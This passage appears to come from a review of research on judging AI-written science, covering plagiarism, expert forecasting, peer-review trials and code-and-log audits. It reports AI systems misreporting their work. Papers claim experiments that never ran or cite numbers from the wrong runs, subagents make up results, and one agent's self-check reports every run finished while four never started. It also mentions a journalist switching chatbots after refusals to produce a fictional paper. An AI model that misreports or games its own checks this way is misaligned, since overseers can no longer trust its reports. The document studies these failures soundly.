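Such a test should also include human work. Gupta and Pruthi had no human-written documents for comparison, and their peer reviewers objected to this too. They instead used a language model to search old conference reviews of 990 human-written papers for complaints of similar severity, and found them for between 0.8% and 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference. But those reviewers had not been told to look for copying. If ordinary reviewers overlook it in AI-written work, they presumably overlook it in human work too, so these rates are probably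 too low. The study found that copying was common in the AI documents, at 24%, but did not establish how much more common it was than in human proposals.

The team behind The AI Scientist used this gap in its reply to the criticism, arguing that many of the overlaps were missing citations of a kind that human authors often omit too. That may be true, but only a comparable search of human papers could settle it. The argument answers the accusation of plagiarism better than the doubt about novelty, because an existing method is not new even if its author honestly forgot to cite it. Other cases are harder to classify. One AI-written manuscript closely resembled the methods of Byeongjun Park, a researcher, but he did not consider the two similar enough to call it plagiarism.

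Another objection was that Si's system may have copied because it searches for papers before writing. Gupta and Pruthi replied that nearly all such systems do this, and that the model had been instructed not to copy the papers it found. Si's system also had its own check against existing papers, but human experts still confirmed close matches in about a quarter of all the documents.

### Automatic detectors

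Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the searching. They had a language model write 480 proposals, each deliberately copied from one existing paper, then checked them for copying using two language models, with and without a search engine for scientific papers. They also tried OpenScholar, an AI system that searches the scientific literature, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker.

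None of these methods detected copying accurately enough to rely on, except when the researchers gave a language model both the source paper and the copy. Otherwise, the detectors could not reliably find the source among all published papers. Checkers that compare wording have an additional problem, because a language model can describe a copied method in entirely new words.

These cases were planted, and a model told to copy one paper may leave clearer traces than one that blends several papers unprompted. The detectors' failure on the planted copies therefore suggests that they would do no better on unprompted copying.

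### Experts as forecasters

A reviewer of proposals has to judge both whether an idea is new and whether it will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested the second skill by checking experts' predictions against experimental results. Jiaxin Wen, who had also led the 2024 experiment on misleading programs, and his team gave experts short descriptions of two methods with the same purpose, such as getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. The experts predicted which method would win on more benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods.

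The pairs and their results came from published conference papers, with both results in a pair taken from the same paper to make the comparison fair. Language models extracted the descriptions and scores, leaving out any hint of the outcome, and 16 students corrected the mistakes over four rounds. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. This left 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older pairs for training.

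For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues selected 45 pairs on five topics in natural language processing and recruited five researchers for each topic. About two thirds of the 25 researchers had published on their topic. They spent an average of 9.1 minutes on each pair. The table gives the results on the 45 pairs.

| Forecaster | Correct, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
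| Best expert on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| Trained AI system | 29 (64.4%) |

The experts' majority vote was no better than a coin toss. With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest ability to predict results. The figure for the best experts is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because Wen and colleagues identified them by their scores on these same pairs. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average.

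Agreement among the experts was similarly low. An individual expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with 75.8% for conference decisions. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, which raises the figure. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 68.75% of the time, only slightly less often than the experts did.

Some of the experts' errors came from a shared preference for mathematically complex methods, which they often chose even when those methods had turned out worse. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

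Wen's experts had little time and saw only summaries, so more time or a full proposal might have helped. But Si's reviewers spent more than three times as long on each proposal, and their predictions of effectiveness still had almost no correlation with the results. Although Wen's experts compared two methods and Si's reviewers scored one idea at a time, both studies suggest that experts find it very hard to predict which methods will work.

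### A model trained on past results

The AI system did better than the experts after training on the 6,000 older pairs. It used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, and read related papers before each prediction. On the full test set it was right 77% of the time, up from 51.9% before training. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, so the model could not simply have memorised the results.

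Wen and colleagues asked models for each prediction twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and counted it as wrong if the answers differed. This rule makes the test harder for models. A model choosing at random each time would score only 25%, so untrained models that scored around 50% did somewhat better than the paper's description, "random guessing," suggests. The rule also makes the trained system's lead over the experts more convincing, although that lead was only seven of the 45 pairs.

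The system might have done well just by guessing which idea was the paper's own, since researchers usually publish a new method because it beats older ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, but this had little effect. In 34 of 289 further tests suggested by a language model, accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where a feature the system might favour pointed to the wrong answer. Complexity was one such feature, so the system may share some of the experts' preference for complicated methods.

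The test closest to practice used 35 ideas from Si's execution study, about half of them written by AI. None had appeared online. Wen and colleagues' system predicted whether each new idea had beaten the existing method it was compared with. Excluding ties, it was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the new idea won, and if one side won most of the time, always picking that side might have worked about as well.

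Even a more accurate forecaster would leave a supervisor with little to check, because the version that worked gives only an answer. Wen and colleagues describe it as a black box that offers people little beyond a ranking. Training the model to explain its reasoning before answering removed the benefit, and accuracy fell to about 48%. Saunders and colleagues had the same difficulty with summaries, where a model's bare ratings could be more useful than its written critiques.

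*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which smaller models trained for the task matched or beat the leading general-purpose models at comparing ideas. Its data also came from natural language processing, and it does not measure whether such forecasts help researchers choose better projects.

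## AI-written papers sent to peer review, 2025–2026

Unlike a proposal, a finished paper gives reviewers results to examine. Since 2025, several groups have sent complete AI-written papers to the reviewers of real conferences, and a journalist has used two more to test a journal's checks. The best documented trial was at an ICLR workshop. The team behind it published the papers, most of the reviews and its own inspection of the code, so readers can compare what the reviewers noticed with what was wrong.

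### The trial at the ICLR workshop

The papers came from The AI Scientist-v2, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers in Canada and Britain. The previous version needed people to supply starting code for each topic, but v2 writes its own. It tries many variants of an experiment and develops the ones that a language model rates best, taking at most 15 hours per paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in a technical report, and the same team's 2026 paper in *Nature* adds details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the code, so the number of errors is a poor guide to how many newer systems would make.

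ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the trial, and the University of British Columbia gave it ethics approval. The team decided beforehand to withdraw any AI-written paper the reviewers accepted, because researchers had not yet agreed whether such papers should be published. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results, meaning reports of methods that did not work as hoped. Yamada and colleagues report in *Nature* that they tried no other venue.

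People heavily filtered the system's output before it reached reviewers. The system proposed about 20 ideas on the workshop's theme, then about 20 more after the team asked for practical subjects such as finance and agriculture. The team picked three ideas, ran the system several times on each and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. The team checked that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and that the formatting was right. Nobody edited the text, code or figures, but the team downloaded a dataset by hand for a paper on detecting crop pests because the system had trouble obtaining real-world data by itself.

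The three manuscripts were reviewed alongside 40 others. The organisers warned reviewers that some submissions might be AI-generated and let them opt out of reviewing such papers, but did not tell them which ones. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) gives a similar account. The technical report also states that reviewers learned of the experiment only after the review. They probably knew that AI papers might be present but not that a research team was testing the process. Such a warning could make reviewers more suspicious of every paper, including those written by humans.

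The table shows the workshop reviewers' scores and the scores the team gave its own papers, all out of 10. On the workshop's form, a 6 meant marginally above the acceptance threshold and a 3 meant clear rejection.

| Subject of the paper | Workshop reviewers | Team, by workshop standards | Team, by conference standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning arithmetic | 6, 7, 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Detecting crop pests | 3, 7, 4 | 3 | 2 |
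| Training on wrong labels | 3, 3 (two published reviews) | 3 | 2 |

The arithmetic paper's average score of 6.33 put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers never formally accepted it. They knew the team would withdraw it, so they skipped the last step, weighing up the reviews. Sakana AI concedes that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper at that step, but according to the *Nature* paper they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The team judged the paper borderline for a workshop and none of the three good enough for the main conference.

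### Errors in the paper that passed

The arithmetic paper tested a way to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as a new sum made of digits it was trained on. The method penalises the network during training if its internal representation changes sharply from one symbol to the next. The paper reported that the penalty did not help and sometimes made performance worse.

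Testing whether a network can handle new combinations requires questions that are absent from its training data, but the team found that many of the test questions also appeared there. The code generated the training and test sets separately, choosing two numbers from 1 to 9 and an operator at random for each question. When the team generated ten such datasets with addition and multiplication, an average of about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

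The true figure was probably close to 100%. Two operators allow only 81 × 2 = 162 different questions. The team's check used 1,000 training examples, and that many random draws would miss any particular question only about 0.2% of the time. A test set of 200 examples contains about 115 different questions, or 57%, so the team seems to have counted each repeated question only once. Either way, a network could have answered most of the test from memory, so the experiment provides little evidence about new combinations.

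The paper also misdescribed its method. It implied that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, the running memory that combines the symbols processed so far. In the code, the penalty applied to the embeddings, which represent each symbol before the network combines them. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 repeated the wrong description. According to the team's summary, all three reviewers asked why penalising changes in the hidden states should help, so apparently they had all accepted that description.

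Several settings listed in the appendix did not match the code. Other errors were visible without the code. A caption misdescribed a graph of the network's error, which rose as the task became harder. According to the text, adding an attention mechanism, which lets the network weigh different parts of the input, made little difference to performance, but a figure showed that version doing much better than the standard one. The paper cited a 2016 textbook for a well-known type of network instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997.

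Neither of the two published reviews mentions any of these errors, nor does the team's summary of all three reviews. The third reviewer did not reply when the team asked for permission to publish. The reviewers asked for a better explanation of the method, more kinds of network and more varied tasks. These requests were fair, and the team also found the experiments too narrow, but the requests concerned omissions rather than errors. One reviewer wrote that the paper tested only one type of network, overlooking the version with attention and a comparison with another type in the appendix. One reviewer who gave a 6 rated their confidence 2, which the form defined as being quite likely not to have understood central parts of the paper.

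The team's list of these natural flaws is probably incomplete, but it is a reasonable ground truth because the team had built the system and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its mistakes. However, nobody inspected the code behind the 40 other submissions, and some of them may have contained equally serious errors. The trial therefore cannot show whether the reviewers were worse at checking AI papers than human ones.

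### Experiments that never took place

Both rejected papers contained integrity failures, which are claims that a paper's own records contradict or do not support. The paper on wrong labels studied how errors in training data affect the accuracy of a model's confidence in its answers. It reported that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, had helped only marginally. The system had written code for this correction but never used it. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the system wrote the paper partly from its plans and unused code and did not notice that the experiment had never been run.

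Both reviewers came close to noticing that the experiment was missing, but neither suggested it. One complained that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, and the other could not see how the evidence supported the paper's main claim. They also had easier grounds for rejection, since the paper had unreadable figures and question marks in place of references, and one reviewer called it a late draft. A tidier version with an invented table of results might have been harder to reject.

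The paper on crop pests claimed to have studied "multi-dataset training", which normally means training one model on several datasets. The system tried this and failed, then used simpler code that trained a separate model on each dataset. A reviewer who gave the paper a 3 found the term unclear and pointed out that the datasets had different numbers of categories. Another, who gave it a 7, described multi-dataset training as one of the paper's ways of making models more robust.

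The team also did not catch these false claims when selecting the manuscripts, even though, according to the *Nature* paper, one criterion was that the code correctly implemented the idea. The team may have applied this criterion loosely at first and found the discrepancies only when it later inspected the manuscripts more closely. It had access to all of the code, and its published comments on each manuscript are far more detailed than any of the workshop reviews.

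### What passing showed at this workshop

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three papers each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, there would be a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one got in, so at least one acceptance would be expected from three typical submissions. There would be a 22% chance that no more than one got in. One acceptance out of three is therefore a slightly poor result for the AI papers, but three papers are too few to show that they were worse than average.

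Sakana AI later restated this ranking, saying the paper had scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. That is a real achievement for a system working without edits, but the comparison is between one selected AI paper and everything that people submitted. The ranking also depends on three reviewers, two of whom placed the paper just above the threshold. The two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same papers, so different reviewers might well have rejected this one. Reviewers also disagreed about the pest paper, whose scores of 3 and 7 correspond to clear rejection and acceptance.

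The workshop's focus on negative results also makes faulty experiments harder to spot. A faulty experiment often makes a good method look useless, and a paper that honestly reports this outcome looks like a genuine negative result. A reviewer at an ordinary venue might question a very large improvement, but a reported failure gives less reason for suspicion. Sakana AI defends the choice of workshop by arguing that science needs somewhere to publish negative results. It does, but such results are informative only if the experiment could have detected a benefit, which is doubtful for the arithmetic paper because its training and test questions overlap.

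In *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues call blind submission perhaps the ultimate and fairest test of an AI scientist's work. It is fair because reviewers apply the same standards to everyone, but it would test correctness only if those standards reliably excluded incorrect papers. In the trial, reviewers found an unedited AI paper good enough for a workshop. The later inspection showed that the paper's main test was badly flawed, which the reviewers had not noticed.

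### How selection changes the meaning of an acceptance

Suppose a company's AI system writes only unsound papers, and reviewers mistakenly accept one in 20 of them. If the company submits 20 papers, it can expect one acceptance and has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). With 60 papers, the chance is 95%. If the company then announces an acceptance but not the rejections, the public learns that an AI-written paper has passed peer review. The announcement would be accurate, even though the accepted paper is unsound and reviewers reject 95% of the system's papers.

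Another company might submit a single paper from a system whose work is usually good and make an identical announcement. To tell the two apart, a reader has to know how many papers each company submitted and how many it generated, since a company can generate 20 papers and have experts choose the most convincing one to submit. Experts who check the code may remove unsound papers, but if they judge by the same impressions as the reviewers, they will mostly choose papers that reviewers like, whether or not the results are right.

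The number of submissions in the ICLR trial is public, and the team is known to have tried no other venue, so there were no unreported rejections. But the team does not say how many times it ran the system on each idea, so nobody can calculate what share of its manuscripts would have passed. Yamada and colleagues say openly that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survived peer review, and that they left the success rate for later work.

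They also argue that the selection only saved money, because without it the system would still have written the same three papers, along with many others. This is a good answer to the suspicion that people secretly did the research. It does not help someone who has to rely on the system's output, because that person would receive the other papers too. Reviewers would have to assess them all, or experts would have to filter them first, as the team did by reading manuscripts and checking code. If experts filter the papers, the result measures the experts and the system together.

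Papers that can be produced quickly also give unreliable reviewers more chances to make a mistake. If each venue accepts an unsound paper 30% of the time, and the author sends it to up to three venues in turn, the chance that one accepts it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, assuming independent decisions. People also resubmit rejected papers, but they take much longer to write a new one than The AI Scientist-v2, which needs at most 15 hours.

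### Carl and Zochi

In 2025, Autoscience presented its system Carl as the first AI system to produce academically peer-reviewed research. Intology had a paper by its system Zochi accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on natural language processing. Yamada and colleagues list both among systems with varying degrees of human oversight.

In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI criticises an unnamed group, probably Autoscience, that had submitted partly AI-written papers to ICLR's Tiny Papers track. According to the footnote, people wrote the related-work sections, polished the language and corrected citations and formatting. The reviewers' average recommendation was to reject the papers, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted them anyway. Sakana AI was competing for the same claim to be first, so it had an interest in stressing these differences. If its account is right,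 the acceptances reflect the track's policy more than the reviewers' opinions.

ACL is harder to get into than a workshop, so the acceptance of Zochi's paper there is better evidence that an AI system can contribute to a paper that specialists value. Like any single success, it is weaker evidence about the system's usual output. How much it shows depends on how many papers Intology generated and submitted, who chose among them, how much people edited the text, and whether the reviewers knew that an AI system had been involved. An ACL reviewer who was not looking for AI errors could also have overlooked the kind of discrepancy between paper and code that the ICLR reviewers missed.

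### A larger set of submissions and a very small one

At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-written research, language models scored 253 papers, and a human expert also scored 79 of them. The conference accepted 48 of the 253 (19%). The rejections are public, which removes one source of selection bias, but submitters could still have chosen their papers from a larger number of drafts.

Experts and models can be compared only on the 79 papers that both assessed. No human judged the other 174, so it is unknown how many good papers the models underrated among them. If the models' scores helped decide which papers the experts saw, the 79 would be more alike in quality than the full set, which by itself would tend to lower the correlation between human and model scores. Neither score is a check against the underlying experiments.

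In a March 2026 double-blind evaluation of a system called the Medical AI Scientist, ten experts rated five of its papers and 15 human-written papers on medical AI. Five papers are too few to show what the system usually produces.

Suppose the true quality of papers in each group varies with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between an average of five papers and an average of 15 then has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/15), or about half a point, and a margin of error of about one point in either direction. AI papers that were noticeably worse than human ones could therefore score the same by luck. Having ten experts makes each paper's score more reliable but does not make up for the small number of papers.

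The sample is even less informative about serious errors. If all five AI papers had been sound, the system might still write unsound papers 45% of the time, because a system with that error rate would produce five sound papers in a row about once in 20 attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The result also depends on how the researchers chose both sets of papers. Comparing five of the system's best papers with 15 average human ones would repeat the imbalance in the 2024 study of research ideas.

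### The trial at IEEE Access

In the ICLR trial, the team removed badly formatted papers before submission. A 2026 experiment by the journalist Benjamin Skuse tested how AI-written papers fare in a journal's first checks, before peer review. He submitted two papers on optical solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel, to *IEEE Access*, a journal of the engineering association IEEE, and described the experiment in the association's magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*. 林 (2026) reports in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*, a Taiwanese news story about Skuse's article, that the journal had agreed to the test beforehand and that neither paper reached peer review.

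For the first paper, Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to write up a study that never took place. He generated each section separately and switched to the other chatbot if one refused. This took more than 20 prompts, according to HeadTopics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革*, a Japanese summary. One of the journal's research integrity tools flagged 12 invented references, and another could not verify 24. When Skuse asked Gemini to check the paper, it reported seven invented references.

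Skuse also showed the paper to Gaetano Assanto, a soliton specialist he had worked with before. Assanto found the format professional, but thought the abstract had too many abbreviations and some of the physical claims were doubtful. His comments are the closest the trial came to peer review. News accounts do not report that he recognised the study as fictional.

FARS, an automated research system that runs its own computational experiments, produced the second paper within a day. Before handing it over, Skuse deleted a passage disclosing the use of an automated system and put his own name on the paper. Jenny Mahoney, an editor at the journal, found no invented references this time, but said her team would reject the paper because it relied heavily on preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures that the integrity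 tools had missed.

The journal rejected both papers for reasons that had little to do with whether their results were true. Invented references are a strong reason to distrust a paper, and they exposed one whose experiments were fictional. But an author could quickly replace them with real references, and the experiments would still be fictional. A long list of preprints is weaker evidence, especially in fields where researchers routinely cite them. Mahoney also knew about the test in advance, so she may have examined the figures more closely than those in an ordinary submission. HeadTopics concludes that such papers would currently have difficulty getting past a publisher's automatic checks and its reviewers. The trial supports only the claim about automatic checks, because the journal's reviewers never saw the papers.

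Reviewers elsewhere have let invented references through. GPTZero, a company that sells citation-checking software, examined 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the company found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them, or about 1%. One paper had 15, and another cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith". At least three reviewers had assessed each submission, and the conference had rejected about three quarters of submissions.

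Any of the reviewers could have found the invented citations by looking them up. Such citations do not prove that an AI system wrote the whole paper or that its results are false. Software is well suited to checking references because it can compare every one with a database, and a journal can run it before asking anyone to review. It would have found nothing wrong with the references in the FARS paper. Checking that paper's results would require examining or repeating its experiments, and nobody has yet independently verified the results.

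## Reviews that check papers against code, logs and proofs, 2026

The reviewers at the ICLR workshop saw only the manuscripts, and the worst errors in the arithmetic paper were found when its makers compared it with their system's code. In 2026, several teams also judged papers by their artifact traces, meaning the code, logs and raw outputs behind them. One large human review of this kind covered papers by FARS, the system that wrote Skuse's second submission to *IEEE Access*.

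### 282 reviews of papers by FARS

Analemma, the company that built FARS, gave it nine topics in AI research and let it run for 417 hours. The run produced 166 papers and cost about $186,000, or about $1,120 per paper (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *FARS*). FARS was free to go beyond the nine topics, and more than half of the papers did. The most common new subject was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers. Analemma published all 166 papers, whereas the team behind The AI Scientist-v2 had picked the manuscripts it submitted.

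Analemma recruited reviewers through an open call. It received 583 applications and chose 88 people, mostly PhD students, all of whom had reviewed papers before. Fifty-five completed at least one review, and they wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. Reviewers chose their own papers, with a limit of three reviewers per paper. The other 26 papers received no review.

The review form followed ICLR's, where a 6 is the threshold for acceptance. Analemma asked reviewers not to mark papers down for being short, and to count a hypothesis rigorously disproved by experiment as a real contribution. Reviewers also had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and data. They looked for eight kinds of problem, including invented references, unverifiable results and methods missing from the code. They flagged any problem they considered an integrity failure separately from the rating.

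| Rating | Share of all reviews | Share of reviews with this rating that flagged an integrity failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 or 10 | 0% | n/a |

The average rating was 3.17. Reviewers were more confident when they gave a paper a 0, where their confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5, than when they gave it a 6, where it averaged 3.46. This fits Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion that reviewers identify poor papers better than good ones, although more confident reviewers are not necessarily more accurate.

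### How far the reviewers agreed

Sixteen of the 140 papers had an average rating of 6, the highest rating any reviewer gave. A paper could average 6 only if all its reviewers gave it a 6, which is much likelier with one reviewer than with three. Fourteen of the 16 had a single reviewer, and the other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviewers. One or two of those 95 would probably have averaged 6 even if the 6s had been spread among them at random, so there is little sign that reviewers agreed on which papers were good.

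Reviewers gave identical ratings to 28.4% of these 95 papers. They differed by 2 points, or one step on the scale, on 47.4% and by 4 points on 20.0%. On the remaining four papers (4.2%), one reviewer gave a 0 and another a 6. The average gap between a paper's highest and lowest ratings was 2.00 points. Tang and colleagues consider this in line with the known disagreement at machine learning conferences.

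But reviewers used only four of the six possible ratings, which limited how far apart their ratings could be. Randomly shuffling the same ratings among the papers would have produced an average gap of about 2.3 points, and about 22% of the papers would have received identical ratings. The reviewers therefore agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

Reviewers did little better at agreeing on integrity failures. Forty-seven reviews flagged 39 papers, or 27.9% of those reviewed. Papers had two reviewers on average, so if reviewers of the same paper had always agreed, the 47 flags would have fallen on about 23 papers. If the flags had fallen on reviews at random, they would have covered about 42 papers, which is much closer to the actual 39. This is surprising because reviewers of the same paper could all consult the same records, and whether the code contains a method is a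 matter of fact.

Some of the flags may have been false alarms, and some reviewers may have missed real failures or noticed a problem without considering it serious enough to flag. A language model classified 124 reviews (44.0%) as describing at least one problem of the kinds on the list, compared with the 47 that flagged an integrity failure. Reviewers flagged a failure in 20 of the 22 reviews that mentioned an invented method or comparison and in 16 of the 21 that mentioned fabricated results. They did so in only 22 of the 64 that criticised the experimental design, for example because a paper left out unfavourable runs. In such cases, poor method is harder to distinguish from misrepresentation.

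Tang and colleagues write that the reviewers "reliably caught" the most serious failures. The figures show only that reviewers usually flagged such a failure once they had noticed it. Nobody searched the papers for failures that every reviewer had overlooked, so the share of failures the reviewers caught is unknown. The study also had no comparison group that reviewed the papers without the records, so it can't show how much the records helped.

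Reviewers flagged integrity failures alongside 43.5% of the lowest ratings and 2.0% of the highest, a decline that is also hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues conclude that the failures are concentrated in the weakest papers. The decline could also arise because reviewers lowered their rating after finding a failure, and some may have searched the logs less carefully when they liked a paper.

Analemma selected the reviewers, wrote the standard and ran the process, so the review was not independent of the company. Two of the people who built FARS were also listed as reviewers, though the low ratings show no obvious sign of favouritism. Reviewers used a language model to help with 74.5% of the reviews, and said they used it mainly to polish the language and summarise. A reviewer who relies on a model's summary may check only the parts of the paper it mentions, so the results describe people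 working with AI more than people working alone.

### Judges who had worked on the same question

The FARS reviewers chose papers close to their own interests, but they had not necessarily worked on the same questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to review an AI system's attempts at their own research questions. One paper examined the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about designing a detector for changes in tabular data that could make a model's predictions unreliable.

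The AI system, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. It could search the web, but the human authors' results were not online. The authors gave its paper on personas 2 out of 6, a rejection, and its paper on tabular data 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

Someone who has spent months on a question knows what other people have tried, which data would help to settle it and where the obvious approaches fail. An ordinary reviewer has to work much of this out from the manuscript, where the author presents their choices as reasonable. In the work on tabular data, for instance, the AI system tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He also named the papers that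 had already covered the same material.

Less specialised reviewers might have spotted some of these faults too. The AI system's reviewing assistant read its drafts and also objected that testing six statistics could not show that no statistic would work. But it listed the serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the system responded mostly by adding caveats. The experts' knowledge mattered more for deciding which faults were fatal.

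Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, so misreporting was not why either paper failed. Five times, one of the system's subordinate agents made up or misrepresented a result, but the main agent caught each one before the final draft. A paper can match its records and still fail to answer its question, so checking the records does not replace judging whether the experiments were worth doing.

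Two papers are too few to estimate how often AI systems fail at such work. The judges also co-authored the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace.

The judges also saw no good papers, only two poor attempts, which they rejected. This doesn't show whether they would recognise a sound answer reached by a method they had not considered. To test this, another human team could attempt the same question, and the original authors could review both attempts blind.

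### Conditions set before the papers existed

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of research problems for testing AI systems, also draws on scientists who know the subject, but has them define success in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up projects to their own papers and stated what a successful one would have to achieve. The projects were in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. A language model turned the scientists' requirements into detailed criteria, to which the scientists made 112 edits. The AI systems received the requirements along with the task.

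Nine AI systems each attempted all 15 projects, producing 135 papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper four times against its code and logs. A paper counted as meeting a criterion if it did so in at least three of the four gradings. To pass, it had to meet every criterion for integrity, completeness and scientific success.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions for scientific success. The grader failed 114 (84%) on integrity and judged only one complete. The most common integrity failures were mismatches between a paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work that had not been done (68). Some papers had more than one.

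Many of the discrepancies were small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which later re-examined the grader's verdicts, gives the example of a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when its logs recorded 320. Another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when there had been nine.

Papers also had to meet every one of their integrity criteria, of which each had about 18. If a grader wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that papers actually met, an entirely honest paper would have about a 30% chance of failing (1 − 0.98<sup>18</sup>). But this strict rule explains little of the 84%, because the papers that failed on integrity missed about four criteria each on average. If papers had needed to meet only 90% of the criteria, 104 would still have failed.

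In one of these projects, the records could mislead a reviewer who did not know what they should contain. Claude Fable 5, one of the AI systems, had planned to test four types of method at each of two settings, but the program that launched its experiments left out one setting. The system then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, but based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A reviewer would have had to compare the list with the plan to notice the gap.

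When Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions by hand, they found overly lenient self-checking of this general kind in 58.

### The reliability of the model that graded them

To test the grader, Lee and colleagues had the original papers' authors each read three AI-written follow-ups without knowing which system had written each one. The authors wrote comments on the papers, which the team split into separate criticisms. The grader's criteria covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the authors named, and the grader agreed with the authors on 83% of those covered. It agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved the project's aim.

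The comparison does not show how often the grader fails good work, because it started from criticisms. A grader that failed every paper on every criterion would have agreed with every criticism its criteria covered. The comparison also does not directly test the grader's verdicts on integrity, because the authors were asked about a paper's aims, weaknesses and scientific quality, not whether its claims matched the logs.

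The grader was fairly consistent. In a test on 52 papers, all four gradings gave the same integrity verdict for 86.5% of them. But Lee and colleagues point out that a grader can be consistent and still be wrong.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers using the same criteria. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas the original grader had passed six. The two agreed on 22 of the 30 papers. The figure of 114 failures therefore depends partly on the choice of grader, and nobody has determined which grader is closer to an expert's judgment. The models also ran in different software, which may account for some of the difference.

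GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and may have favoured them. They passed on integrity more often than any other system's (11 of 15). Claude Opus 5.5 also found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's models, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for their lead, though 30 papers are too few to rule it out.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An integrity failure can mean that an AI system invented a result, or that it ran the experiment and misreported the result. To find out which was more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the 211 that reported results, 158 matched the result they were supposed to describe and 53 did not.

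Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the AI system's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. The researchers could not find the other six at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that about 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way. For example, one paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the logs recorded that score for the existing method that the new one was meant to beat.

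This makes checking harder, because a reviewer who searches the logs for 0.9992 will find it and may conclude that the claim is sound. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files, it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A reviewer has to find out which run produced the number and what it measured.

The 81% does not measure how many of the numbers were honest mistakes, because the files contain so many numbers that a wrong one often matches something by coincidence. When the researchers slightly changed reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still appeared somewhere in the files. Many invented numbers would therefore have a match too. In a few cases, the match was in an unrelated line, such as the time a program had taken. A score taken from the competing method is unlikely to be a coincidence,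 but the study cannot reliably separate such mistakes from inventions. A number missing from the files is not necessarily invented, because the system may have calculated it without saving it.

The researchers also built a program that compares the words around a number in a paper with the labels on matching entries in the files. It confirmed 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were correctly reported. But it confirmed only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, and most of the rest were correct too. Such a tool can save reviewers some work, as long as they don't treat an unconfirmed number as evidence against the paper.

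Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the traceable numbers. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the simpler program accepted seven.

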